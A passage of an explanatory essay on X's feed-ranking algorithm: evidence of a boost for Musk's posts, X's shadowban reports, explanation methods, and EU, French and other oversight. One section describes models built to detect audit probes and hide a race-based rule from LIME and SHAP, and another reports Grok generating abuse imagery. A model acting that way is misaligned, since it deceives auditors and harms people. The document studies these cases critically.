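The volunteers' feeds from February 2023 happen to cover these days. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 matched participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. The next largest gain for any account was 39 participants, and the president's official account fell from 74 to 68. Musk's account gained even though the ranked feeds contained posts from fewer accounts, about 47 per person compared with about 85 in the chronological feeds.

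A boost would produce this result, but a system that predicts engagement might produce it without one. More participants followed Musk than any other account, and provocative posts generally did well in the ranked feed. The researchers say their comparison does not establish a cause.

The figures are evidence against the most extreme version of the story, in which the factor of 1,000 stayed in force. If it had, nearly everyone whose candidates included a recent post by Musk should have seen one, but more than half of the participants did not. This is consistent with Platformer's report that the company soon lowered the factor.

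Accounts close to Musk also did well. Musk had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts in the analysis, about twice as many as expected if politics had made no difference. After adjustment for posting style, Musk's attention and the other factors, right-leaning accounts no longer gained more than neutral ones. *Rabble-Rousers* therefore suggests that the algorithm did not reward their politics as such. But if Musk's attention spreads posts and goes mostly to one side, that side still benefits. Musk may also have replied mainly to accounts that were already becoming popular.

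In October 2024, Fortune (2024) ran 12 test accounts that did not follow Musk. His posts appeared in about 90% of their sessions, and every account saw one within its first two sessions. New users were evidently very likely to see Musk's posts, but the experiment cannot show whether he received special treatment without a comparison with other very popular accounts.

### The jump in July 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after someone tried to assassinate Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) examined reactions to posts by Musk and other prominent political accounts from January to late October. They first looked for an abrupt change in the numbers, which they found around mid-July, and then compared Musk's increase with that of the other accounts. The last column below shows how much more Musk's numbers grew than the others'. For example, +52% means that Musk's views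 grew to 2.38 times their earlier level while the others' grew to 1.57 times, since 2.38 divided by 1.57 is about 1.52.

| | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

Musk's extra growth was greatest in views, although Graham and Andrejevic emphasise the retweets and likes. Likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and 46% for the others. A boost could explain Musk's smaller rise, because it would show his posts to people less inclined to like them. News coverage could also explain it, because it would bring curious readers who did not support him.

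The comparison assumes that without special treatment, Musk's numbers would have grown at the same rate as everyone else's. That is doubtful after 13 July, when he became one of the most important figures in the campaign, which could explain the jump without any special treatment. According to the abstract reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, the jump affected every account in the study. A boost for Musk alone could not have caused that, so at least part of the jump came from the news or from a change to the whole platform.

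Tech Policy Press called the findings preliminary, and Graham and Andrejevic say that nobody can be sure without access to X's systems. Their data was also limited because X had restricted researchers' access. Comparing Musk's political posts with those about rockets or cars would be a useful check, because a boost for the account should lift both, while interest in the endorsement should mainly lift the political ones.

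As Leibniz-HBI expected, the 2026 code does not settle the matter either. None of the multipliers listed for August is specific to one person, but a model trained on years of reactions to Musk's posts could still rank those posts highly. If the feed gave Musk extra exposure in the past, some of those reactions resulted from that exposure.

### Combining code, feeds and insiders

The code was most useful for studying the badge. It gave researchers exact numbers to test, and later releases showed that the explicit boost had been removed. Researchers used feeds to measure the size of effects, and in February 2023 the badge's effect in feeds looked much smaller than the multipliers suggested.

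The most specific evidence about Musk came from employees. Outsiders could not have learned from the public code or the feeds that engineers had introduced a factor of 1,000, or that they did so because Musk was unhappy with a post's numbers. But outsiders cannot check an anonymous employee's claims as they can check a file, and employees who talk take a risk. After the story appeared, Musk threatened to go after the employee he suspected.

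Researchers can still use an insider's report to decide when and where to look. Platformer dated the boost to Monday 13 February, two days after researchers began collecting feeds. The published analysis combines all 17 days, but the data are available to other researchers. If enough people took part before and after that Monday, someone could compare how often Musk appeared before the boost, during its first days and after the company lowered it.

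## What an explanation gives the person affected

Most users of X will never audit the ranking algorithm, but they want to know why their post reached so few people or why a stranger's argument is at the top of their feed. A company can answer with a general explanation of how it ranks all posts, the reasons for one decision, or a counterfactual explanation, which names something that would have changed the decision if it had been different.

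Suppose a baker's post gets 40 views instead of the usual 400. "We rank posts by how likely people are to react" is a general explanation. "Our spam detector flagged this post, so we did not recommend it to strangers" explains this particular decision, and the baker can object that the post was not spam. "The detector would have passed the post with one link instead of three" is a counterfactual, and the baker also learns from it what to do next time.

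### General rules and single posts

X's help page *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* gives a general explanation. The ranking uses signals such as whom people follow, which conversations they join and who has blocked or muted them, and never relies on one signal alone. X may also limit a post because it breaks a rule or a local law, seems to be spam or low quality, or is part of an experiment. Technical faults can also hide posts. The baker could find half a dozen possible reasons on this page but not which one applied.

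Facebook has explained individual decisions since 2019 through a menu item called "Why am I seeing this post?", which mentions things like a friendship or the user's past comments. A feed on Bluesky, a social network where outsiders can build feeds for other users, offers a more exact explanation. The feed, also called "For You" but unrelated to X's, finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they liked. On its website, *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*, users can enter the address of a post and see which of their own likes led to it. The method is simple enough that this list can be the actual reason rather than an approximation. X could not easily produce such a list, because Phoenix combines a user's past actions through millions of parameters.

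The For You website also has a page where people can change the settings and see how the ranking changes. One setting divides each post's score by its popularity raised to a chosen power. Suppose a post with a popularity of 10,000 scores 60, and a post with a popularity of 100 scores 12. The popular post ranks first when the power is 0, because the scores stay the same. If the user raises the power to 0.5, the scores become 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6 and 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2, so the obscure post ranks first. A user who tries this has a counterfactual explanation of why the popular post came first.

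### X's "Under the Hood" reports

Many people who post on X suspect a shadowban, a limit on their reach that nobody has told them about. Musk announced in late 2022 that the company was working on a way to tell users about such limits. Nine months later, a designer at X showed mock-ups of the notices (Morris, 2023, *Twitter/X previews what 'shadowbans' will look like*). X released a tool called "Under the Hood" with its code release of 13 August 2026. In the announcement, which Social Media Today quotes, X said users should be able to check whether it was restricting their posts, judge its fairness and understand how it fills their feeds.

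At launch, only a randomly chosen test group could use the tool. Accounts had to be at least a year old and to have posted at least ten times in the previous month. Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker* (2026), by a programmer who makes a browser extension for detecting shadowbans, reproduces a complete report for July 2026, when the account posted 383 times. X had labelled two of those posts (0.52%) SPAM_HIGH_RECALL. According to the report, automated systems had flagged them as possible spam, and X hid them from recommendations to people who don't follow the account. The account itself had no labels.

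Engineers call a detector "high recall" when they have set it to miss as little as possible, which usually makes it flag more innocent posts too. The name is therefore a hint that the label may be a mistake, but few authors would know that. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) ("X's shadowbans are becoming more visible without really becoming clearer") describes another early report, in which two posts had adult-content labels that hid them from minors and from people who didn't follow the account. Begeek complains that users had to decode a raw data file to find this out.

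The early reports did not identify the labelled posts, explain why the detector had flagged them or estimate how many views they had lost. In 2023, X's *Freedom of speech, not reach* reported that posts X restricted for hateful conduct got 81% less reach than "healthy" posts. That figure compares different posts, which might have had different audiences without the labels, so an author can't use it to work out how much reach a label took away. The reports also contain no ranking scores, so they can't show why an unlabelled post did badly, although low scores are probably a more common reason for posts doing badly than labels are.

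X has improved the tool since August:

| Date in 2026 | What users can see |
|---|---|
| 13 August | Monthly totals for each label, in a file that a test group can download |
| September | Limits that local law required, and the country concerned |
| 30 October | The labelled posts themselves, if fewer than 5% of the account's posts had that label |

*X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the September change, and *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (popculturenews, 2026) describes the October one. By November, both free and paying users could get reports if their accounts met the requirements for age and number of posts.

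The 5% rule favours people who post a lot. Someone with 383 posts in a month can have up to 19 with the same label and still see which ones they are. Someone with 20 or fewer, such as an ordinary person who posts three times a week, can't identify even one, because one in 20 is already 5%. The rule may be there to stop spammers from learning which of their messages get past the detector, but a spammer could get round it by adding plenty of harmless posts.

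The reports also arrive late. X generated the July report on 8 August, so an author whose post X had labelled on 1 July would have waited more than five weeks to find out, by which time few posts still have an audience.

Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, suggested giving a language model the published code and one's account data as another way to get an explanation. The model could explain the filters and labels. It would not have Phoenix's live parameters, so any reason it gave for a low score would be a guess, even if it sounded convincing.

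### Penalties that leave no label

Some authors may have received a penalty that their report doesn't mention. In Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, Clayton Bax describes the part of the August code that checks replies for spam. When a reply fails the check, the code sets its ranking score to zero and normally attaches a label. If the author has a high internal reputation score or the grey badge that X gives to governments and international bodies, the code still sets the score to zero but doesn't attach the label. The reports list labels, so such an author would probably find no mention of the penalty in theirs.

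Bax had not seen a report of this happening when he wrote, and only X knows how often it does. In one of the two checks, a filter mostly excludes these accounts before the penalty stage. The gap is clearer in the other check, which covers replies between two people when at least one has more than 15,000 followers.

The code also shows some of the counterfactuals that the reports lack. X treats replies as coordinated spam only if a language model flags at least two posts in the conversation, including the newest reply. X drops the finding if the person who started the conversation has already replied to the author of that newest reply. So an author could learn that a single answer from the original poster would have prevented the penalty. It is harder to learn why the model flagged the posts, because X withholds the model's main instructions and, where it stores the model's reasoning, keeps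 only the last 500 characters.

The code also shows that the check for coordinated spam does not run on replies to anyone with fewer than 1,000 followers. In Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, Bax argues that this threshold and the exemption for governments are policy decisions that X should have included in its announcement. Users could not have discovered either rule from their own reports.

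### Explaining exposure with a simpler model

Labels explain only part of an author's reach. To explain the rest, researchers often train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the ranking algorithm's results.

Varasteh and Burke (2026), in *Why didn't more people see it?*, apply this method to what they call providers, such as musicians whose songs a system recommends. They define an item's exposure as the share of users who have it in their top ten recommendations. If a film is in the top ten for 300 of 6,000 users, its exposure is 5%.

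Varasteh and Burke first trained a recommender on records of what people had watched or listened to. They then had it produce a top-ten list for every user and calculated the exposure of every item. Next, they trained the surrogate to predict exposure from six to eight facts about each item, such as its popularity and release year. The surrogate consists of several hundred small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They trained it on 80% of the items and tested it on the other 20%.

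They did this for three recommenders and two public datasets, one with 6,040 users and 3,953 films, the other with 24,631 users and 6,584 pieces of music. The accuracy figure, R², is the proportion of the variation in exposure that the surrogate accounts for. A surrogate that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

| Recommender | R², films | Most important factor | R², music | Most important factor |
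|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, a neural network | 0.85 | Similar users' histories | 0.87 | Similar users' histories and related items, equally |
| VAE, a probabilistic model | 0.93 | Similar users' histories | 0.87 | Popularity |
| BPR, which learns to put pairs of items in order | 0.83 | Popularity | 0.88 | Popularity |

"Similar users' histories" means how often the item appears in the records of people whose tastes resemble those of the users who received it.

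With BPR, a musician could learn that a song got little exposure mainly because few people had played it. The musician can't do much with this information, because the only factors a provider controls, the release year and two measures of the sound, hardly counted. Varasteh and Burke accept that their explanations are a diagnosis and not advice, but expect them to replace some of the theories that providers invent about why their work gets little exposure. The platform could use the results more directly, for example by reducing the influence of popularity.

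The high accuracy needs some caution because four of the factors describe the users who received the item, and Varasteh and Burke set them to zero if nobody did. The surrogate can therefore identify an item with no exposure by the zero. They reply that they want to describe the recommendations, not to predict what would happen if something changed, and that one of the four factors contributed almost nothing. The second point is not convincing, because the trees need only one of the zeros to identify such an item, and the other three factors would then look useless. The popularity result avoids this problem because popularity does not depend on who received the item. By itself, popularity accounted for 60–70% of the variation in music exposure with VAE and BPR.

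All of this work used stored data and standard recommenders. X could fit a surrogate to its own feed, since it knows how many people saw each post and what each post was like. Outsiders could try with public view counts, but they would lack most of the data about viewers.

### One decision, several true explanations

An explanation based on a surrogate model may be wrong about the reasons for a system's results, even if the surrogate's results match. Even an accurate explanation can mislead if the company chose it from several possible explanations.

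Suppose a platform demotes a post only if it contains a link and comes from a new account. It demotes such a post, and the user asks why. The platform could truthfully answer "because it contained a link" or "because your account is new", since the post would not have been demoted if either had been different. Shapley values, a popular method that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added, would attribute half of the demotion to each. A company that didn't want to admit that it suppresses links could truthfully mention only the account's age.

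In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argue that such explanations fail when the person giving one and the person receiving it have opposing interests. The company chooses the method, its settings and the cases used for comparison. Different choices give different explanations of the same decision, and usually nobody can single one out as correct. Someone with enough access to check the explanation could often test the system directly instead.

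*Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (2020), by Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, shows that an online service can always lie about its reason for a single decision. The paper compares the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their race and blames their shoes. The customer can't disprove this from one refusal. Similarly, a service can use a forbidden factor to make the decision, find an acceptable rule that would have given the same result for this person, and present that rule as the reason. To catch the lie, people would need to find two decisions that contradict each other under the stated rules, such as one customer refused for their shoes and another admitted in the same shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan found that even someone who requests several explanations has a low chance of finding such a pair in practical settings.

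A dishonest company can also design a model so that outsiders' tools give misleading explanations of its results. Some of these tools create artificial cases by slightly altering a real one, then measure how the result changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that based its decisions about real people on race but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an artificial case. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, then reported mostly the harmless rule.

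Later work has found partial defences. *Washing the Unwashable*, by Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022), found that a surrogate built to make an unfair system look fair tends to imitate that system much better for some groups of people than for others. Auditors can measure this difference if they have enough of the system's real decisions. *ExpProof*, by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues (2025), responds to Bordt's criticism with zero-knowledge proofs. The company commits to its model and proves that it calculated the explanation from that model by an agreed method, so it can no longer invent a reason or pick a method after seeing the results. But someone still has to choose the method beforehand, and the choice between the link and the new account would only move to that stage.

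None of this is evidence that X has lied in its reports. Users could make lying riskier by pooling the reports, because a false explanation would have to fit many people's posts at once. The October change helps with this because volunteers can now compare labelled posts with similar unlabelled ones.

### A European court on formulas

The EU Court of Justice considered what counts as an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its result, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

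The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and in language people can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, one that tells the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

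By that standard, X's published code and scoring formula would not by themselves explain a decision to the person affected. But the ruling concerns decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing someone a contract can meet that test, while ranking their holiday photo fortieth almost certainly does not. Cases in between are harder to judge. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X's temporary restriction of Danny Mekić's account was serious enough, partly because he used the account for work. The reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet* could therefore apply to a label that cuts someone off from their professional audience, but it is unlikely to give every author a right to learn why a post scored badly.

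The ruling also partly addresses the concern raised by Bordt and colleagues. The Court requires the explanation to describe the principles that the company really used, so a flattering story would not be enough. An individual still can't check this alone, so inspection by an authority matters more than the wording of the explanation. Companies can also be selective about which counterfactuals they present, and this applies to the ones the Court recommends as much as to any others.

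### Seeing and holding to account

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that better explanations would solve the problem. They criticise the idea that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. If the people who run a system can ignore what others find, disclosure changes nothing. A company can hide important facts by releasing a great deal of material, and a snapshot of a system soon goes out of date. Disclosure also leaves it to individuals to study the information and act sensibly on it. Ananny and Crawford see an algorithm as a combination of code, people, habits and institutions, so they want accountability to cover how these work together, not just the code.

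X's reports fit much of this criticism. X decides which labels exist, who gets a report and how much it contains, and an author who dislikes a report has to raise it with X. But disclosure can still help people with little power to complain, disprove false claims and choose something else.

Complaints are the weakest of the three on X. X's *Our range of enforcement options* says that since April 2023 the company has put visible labels on posts whose reach it limits for breaking its rules, and that authors can appeal. People can't appeal against a label they don't know about, so the reports remove one obstacle. The sample report links to that page but offers no appeal against the spam label. Even a successful appeal would come weeks after most people had stopped looking at the post. The best measure of the reports' value for complaints would be how many labels X removes because of them.

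Disclosure has been more useful for disproving false claims. Messing used the 2023 code to show that a supposed penalty on posts about Ukraine belonged to a different product. Reports can also correct an individual's false belief. Someone who believed that X was hiding everything they wrote would have to reconsider on learning that two of their 383 posts had a label. A report that shows no labels is weaker evidence, given the penalties that Bax found and the missing scores.

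### Feeds that people can change

Bluesky is a better place than X to test whether disclosure helps people choose, because its users can remove the default feed and install one that somebody else built (Bluesky, *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds*, 2023). *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents one such feed, MySky, which DiResta and Jonathan Stray developed out of work that included the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

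MySky's settings panel shows the whole ranking process as it runs, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) explains that MySky collects posts from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, posts by authors or on topics the user has reacted to before, and popular posts from elsewhere. When ranking them, it considers whether each post seems constructive. An angry post can qualify if it helps people deal with a disagreement instead of just provoking more reactions. According to Stray's *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (2026), the code is open and the project shares data as far as privacy allows.

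More than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026. That is good evidence that some people want an alternative, though it is a tiny share of Bluesky's tens of millions of accounts. It doesn't show how many MySky users open the panel, change a setting or understand what the change did. MySky's developers could count the first two, and could test understanding by asking people to predict the effect of a setting before they try it.

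The panel also can't resolve disagreements about what "constructive" means. A user can see that constructiveness affects the ranking and still disagree with MySky's judgement of a particular post. But they can change the settings or switch to another feed without losing their account or the people they follow. X's users can read much of the code that ranks their feeds, but they can't change any of it. MySky therefore supports both the claim that disclosure helps people choose and Ananny and Crawford's argument, because the information is useful mainly to people who can act on it.

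Readers control the settings of their own feeds. An author whose posts MySky ranks low can study its code and find out why, but can't change the settings in anyone else's feed. Most complaints about shadowbans come from authors, and giving readers more control could reduce an author's reach if readers choose to see less of that author.

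## Who can demand more than publication

People who post on X can read its code and their own reports, but they can't make the company answer questions, as some public authorities can. In the European Union, those authorities get their powers mainly from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which puts its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces those duties with the help of a national regulator in each country, called a Digital Services Coordinator. X's European company is in Dublin, so its coordinator is the Irish media regulator.

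### From a plain statement to an inspection

| Provision of the DSA | Who gets something | What a public repository does not give |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27: main parameters | Users | A statement in plain language that the company is legally bound by |
| Articles 34 and 35: risks | Regulators, and later the public | The company's assessment of the harm its ranking may do, and a duty to reduce it |
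| Article 37: yearly audit | Auditors, and later the public | Internal data, access to premises and answers from staff |
| Article 38: feed without profiling | Users | A way to avoid the personalised ranking |
| Article 40: data and explanations | Regulators and approved researchers | Test results, unpublished data and the reasons for a design |
| Articles 69 and 72: inspection and monitoring | The Commission | Access to the databases and algorithms themselves |

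A statement of the main parameters under Article 27 is far less detailed than X's code, but a false one would break the law. If X's published ranking weights were a month out of date, X would only have broken a promise Musk made.

The risk assessment covers matters that code can't show. At least once a year, and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical impact, a platform must examine how its service might spread illegal content or harm elections, public health, minors or fundamental rights. This must include the design of its recommender system. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks, and lists adapting the recommender system as one way. In a good assessment, X would explain, for instance, what it expected its ranking weight for replies to do to political discussion and what it found when it tested this.

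But the company writes the assessment itself and can leave things out. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. In one report, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 such images in late 2025 and early 2026.

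Auditors are supposed to catch gaps like this. The law firm Freshfields says they judge whether the measures against risks are adequate and effective, and how transparent the algorithms are. They could read what X keeps out of its repository, such as Grok's instructions. They grade the platform's compliance as positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the grade is positive, the platform must say within a month what it will change, or why it won't. Article 42, in the Council of the EU's text of the Act, requires the platform to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. The platform may cut confidential passages, but must send regulators the complete report and its reasons for each cut.

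The first reports, from late 2024, revealed little about feeds. Several auditors declined to give an opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the reports contained the least information about some of the systems that most worried regulators. The platform also chooses and pays its auditor. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning that, without concrete methods for testing recommender systems, such audits could turn into "audit-washing".

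Article 38 also helps researchers. It guarantees EU users the option of a feed without profiling, and most output audits use a chronological feed of this kind as their baseline.

### Questions that X has to answer

Regulators can demand the data they need to check whether a platform complies, and an explanation of how its recommender system works. *DSA Recital 96*, part of the Act's preamble, mentions data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of such systems. A regulator could therefore ask how often Grok's spam label is wrong, or what X's own experiments found about ragebait.

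Article 72, which Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025) reproduces, also lets the Commission order access to a platform's databases and algorithms and require the platform to keep relevant documents. Article 69 lets inspectors enter offices, copy records and ask staff to explain the systems on the spot. The inspectors don't need the platform's invitation, unlike the reviewers Musk has promised to let in. A platform risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, and up to 1% for giving incorrect or misleading answers.

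The Commission could, for example, order X to say whether its penalty for posts written to attract replies was on, since when, and for which groups of users.

The European Commission used some of its investigative powers on X in January 2025. It asked for internal documents about the recommender system and recent changes to it, and ordered X to keep documents about any further changes until the end of that year. It also asked for access to some of X's technical interfaces so that Commission staff could study how posts spread. X's big code update of September 2025 fell within that period, so X should still have records of why it made changes that Bekavac and Mayer could only describe.

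The public sees little of what regulators obtain. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*), regulators may use the data only to monitor and assess compliance, and must take account of the interests of the platform and its users. Outsiders may not learn what the Commission found until years later, from a decision with the sensitive parts removed.

### Data for researchers

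Researchers can also get unpublished data through a slower procedure. A team studying how a paid checkmark affects a post's score, for example, could request Phoenix's predictions for a large sample of posts. The team can apply to the Irish coordinator, which makes the decision, or to the coordinator in its own country, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application to the Irish coordinator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can keep the data safe, and publish their results free of charge.

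If the coordinator approves, it sends X a formal request. X has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger its security or trade secrets. If X asks for changes, it must suggest another way to meet the researchers' needs. According to Agence Europe, a news agency in Brussels, the coordinator also decides the technical, legal and organisational arrangements for access.

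The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so an author could not use this procedure to find out what happened to one post. It is unsettled whether the procedure covers source code, because Article 40(4) neither mentions nor excludes it. Researchers could use the 13 dead-ends that Bekavac and Mayer found as a list of things to request.

Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025. No published study of X's ranking seems to have come from such an application so far. Approval, delivery and analysis each take months, so it is too early to judge from this whether the procedure works.

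A second route covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and view counts. Researchers don't need formal vetting to use this route, and it is open to non-profit organisations. The platform must provide the data in real time where technically possible. Part of X's first fine was for resisting this kind of access.

### The fine of December 2025

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches. The paid checkmark misled users, who could take it as a sign that X had verified an account. X's advertising archive was not transparent or reliable enough. X's terms also banned researchers from collecting public data independently, and its official procedure hindered them further.

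None of the breaches concerned how X ranks posts, so the fine is not a ruling against the algorithm. The third matters for output audits, which often rely on collecting data in this way.

Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, explains that X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other two breaches. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the resulting plan for advertisements and data. X promised to screen researchers' applications faster, give them public data free of charge and stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping it. The board of national coordinators considered the plan insufficient, particularly its audit arrangements, but the Commission accepted it on 16 July 2026 after clarifying several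 points that X must take into account.

X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit of it, so in December 2026 it was too early to say whether the fine had opened X to researchers. X is also contesting the fine. X's companies, X.AI Holdings and Musk brought three cases against the Commission on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) shows that X.AI Holdings wants the court to annul the whole decision or, failing that, the part addressed to X.AI Holdings.

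### The investigations of X's and TikTok's feeds

The case about X's ranking is separate. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and extended them on 26 January 2026. CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying it would establish whether X had assessed and reduced all the systemic risks of its recommender systems, including the effect of its "switch to a Grok-based recommender system".

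The Commission asked whether, before making the change, X had examined how it would affect people. The code that X published that same month didn't show whether it had.

On the same day, the Commission opened another investigation, into Grok's functions on X. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will include checking whether X submitted a special risk report before introducing them. Vergnolle regards this case as a test of the whole Act because there is little doubt that the material is illegal. If regulators can't act effectively here, they will find it much harder to act on disinformation or addictive design. Vergnolle also notes the American government is pressing the EU to enforce the Act less. The Commission had not announced a decision in either case by early December 2026.

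TikTok's case has gone further, with the Commission reaching a preliminary finding on 6 November 2026 that TikTok's feed breaks the DSA through a "rabbit hole effect". According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, which can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The finding concerns both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it.

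TikTok can still reply to the finding reported in Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) before the Commission decides, although the headline makes the finding sound like an order. The same is true of a preliminary finding on addictive design at Instagram and Facebook, reported in Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*.

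### The criminal inquiry in Paris

French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into X in July 2025 after complaints, one of them from a member of parliament, that it had manipulated its algorithm. One of the offences they cited, distorting the operation of a data processing system, comes from a law written mainly against hackers. Applying it to a company that changes its own system would be unusual. X said prosecutors had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all posts. It refused and called the inquiry politically motivated.

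On 3 February 2026 French police and Europol searched X's office in Paris. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the inquiry by then also covered Grok's sexualised images and Holocaust denial. It cited Deutsche Welle for an allegation that X boosted engagement for far-right content. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May, Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that investigating judges had taken over. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which in France can lead to a trial but is not a conviction.

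*Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) describes a book in which a deputy prosecutor, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for this to happen to Musk in late August. The judges do not appear to have published any finding about the algorithm since then. A criminal court could settle whether someone deliberately changed the ranking for a forbidden purpose, and judges can question individuals about their motives. But it would be poorly suited to judging whether an ordinary ranking weight is too high.

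### Secrets, security and trade agreements

Under the DSA, companies can cite trade secrets to limit who sees the material or how, but not as a general excuse for withholding it. The Act's preamble says that commercial interests should not lead companies to refuse data needed for approved research. The EU's highest court took a similar approach to credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where it left decisions about disputed secrets to authorities and judges.

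Security is a good reason to withhold a spam detector's thresholds from the public, but a weaker one to withhold them from a regulator or from researchers in a secure data room, although every additional copy can leak.

Trade agreements also limit what governments can demand. The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) forbids each country to demand another member's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. Canada therefore could not tell an American platform to publish its ranking code or leave. A regulator or court can still demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or lawsuit, provided it guards against unauthorised disclosure.

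The EU's agreement with Britain has a similar ban, with exceptions for courts and for regulators who enforce online safety laws. Such clauses mainly block compulsory publication and leave room for confidential inspection. Because the exceptions are written for authorities, a government that wanted to give academic researchers access to foreign code would probably have to argue that it was acting through a regulator. Neither clause protects X in the EU, because X is an American company and the EU is not a party to the USMCA.

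In 2024 a US federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate hate speech, disinformation and similar content. X had sued, and the court found that the law probably violated the company's freedom of speech by forcing it to give opinions on controversial subjects. A US version of the DSA's risk assessments could face the same challenge.

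### When the state runs the program

Publication is much easier to argue for when the program belongs to the government, as a Spanish case shows. BOSCO is software that decides whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO turned down some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, and lower courts accepted its arguments about intellectual property and public security.

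In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. It held that citizens must be able to check how public bodies make automated decisions about their rights. It gave intellectual property less weight because the state owned the program and did not sell it. The court also doubted that secrecy made the program safer, since outside readers can find faults.

BOSCO applies rules that already exist in public law. Suppose the law grants a discount to every household with an income below a certain limit, and the code leaves out income earned by one kind of pensioner or counts it twice. A reader can find the mistake by comparing the code with the law. No law specifies which of 1,500 posts a person should see first, so a reader of X's code has nothing comparable to check it against. BOSCO's rules are also written out, while much of X's ranking depends on learned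 parameters that the code doesn't contain.

Publishing BOSCO's code also carries less risk of manipulation than publishing X's. An author who knows X's formula can write posts to suit it, but an applicant who knows BOSCO's income limit still has to have an income below it, and the state can check tax records. Even so, the code won't explain every refusal, because correct code will give the wrong answer if the tax office sends it the wrong income.

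### China's register of algorithms

Since March 2022, China has required companies to register the recommendation algorithms of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company must file the type of algorithm and an assessment of its own system within ten working days of launching the service. The internet regulator publishes a list of registered algorithms with short descriptions. The first list, in August 2022, had 30 entries, including the video app Douyin and the shopping site Taobao. Companies must also let users switch off personal recommendations.

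On paper this resembles parts of the DSA, and in some ways it is stricter, because companies have to file without being asked. But the rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values, and they give independent researchers no right of access like the DSA's. When the Chinese government makes a company change its ranking, the public can hardly check whether the change served users or the government.

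### Whether enforcement changes rankings

Enforcement has changed what algorithms show in cases other than X's. For X, it is still hard to answer the common objection that audits document harm and then nothing happens. The Commission has not decided the case about X's ranking, and X's best-known improvement of 2026, the boost for replies to friends' posts, came from its own staff.

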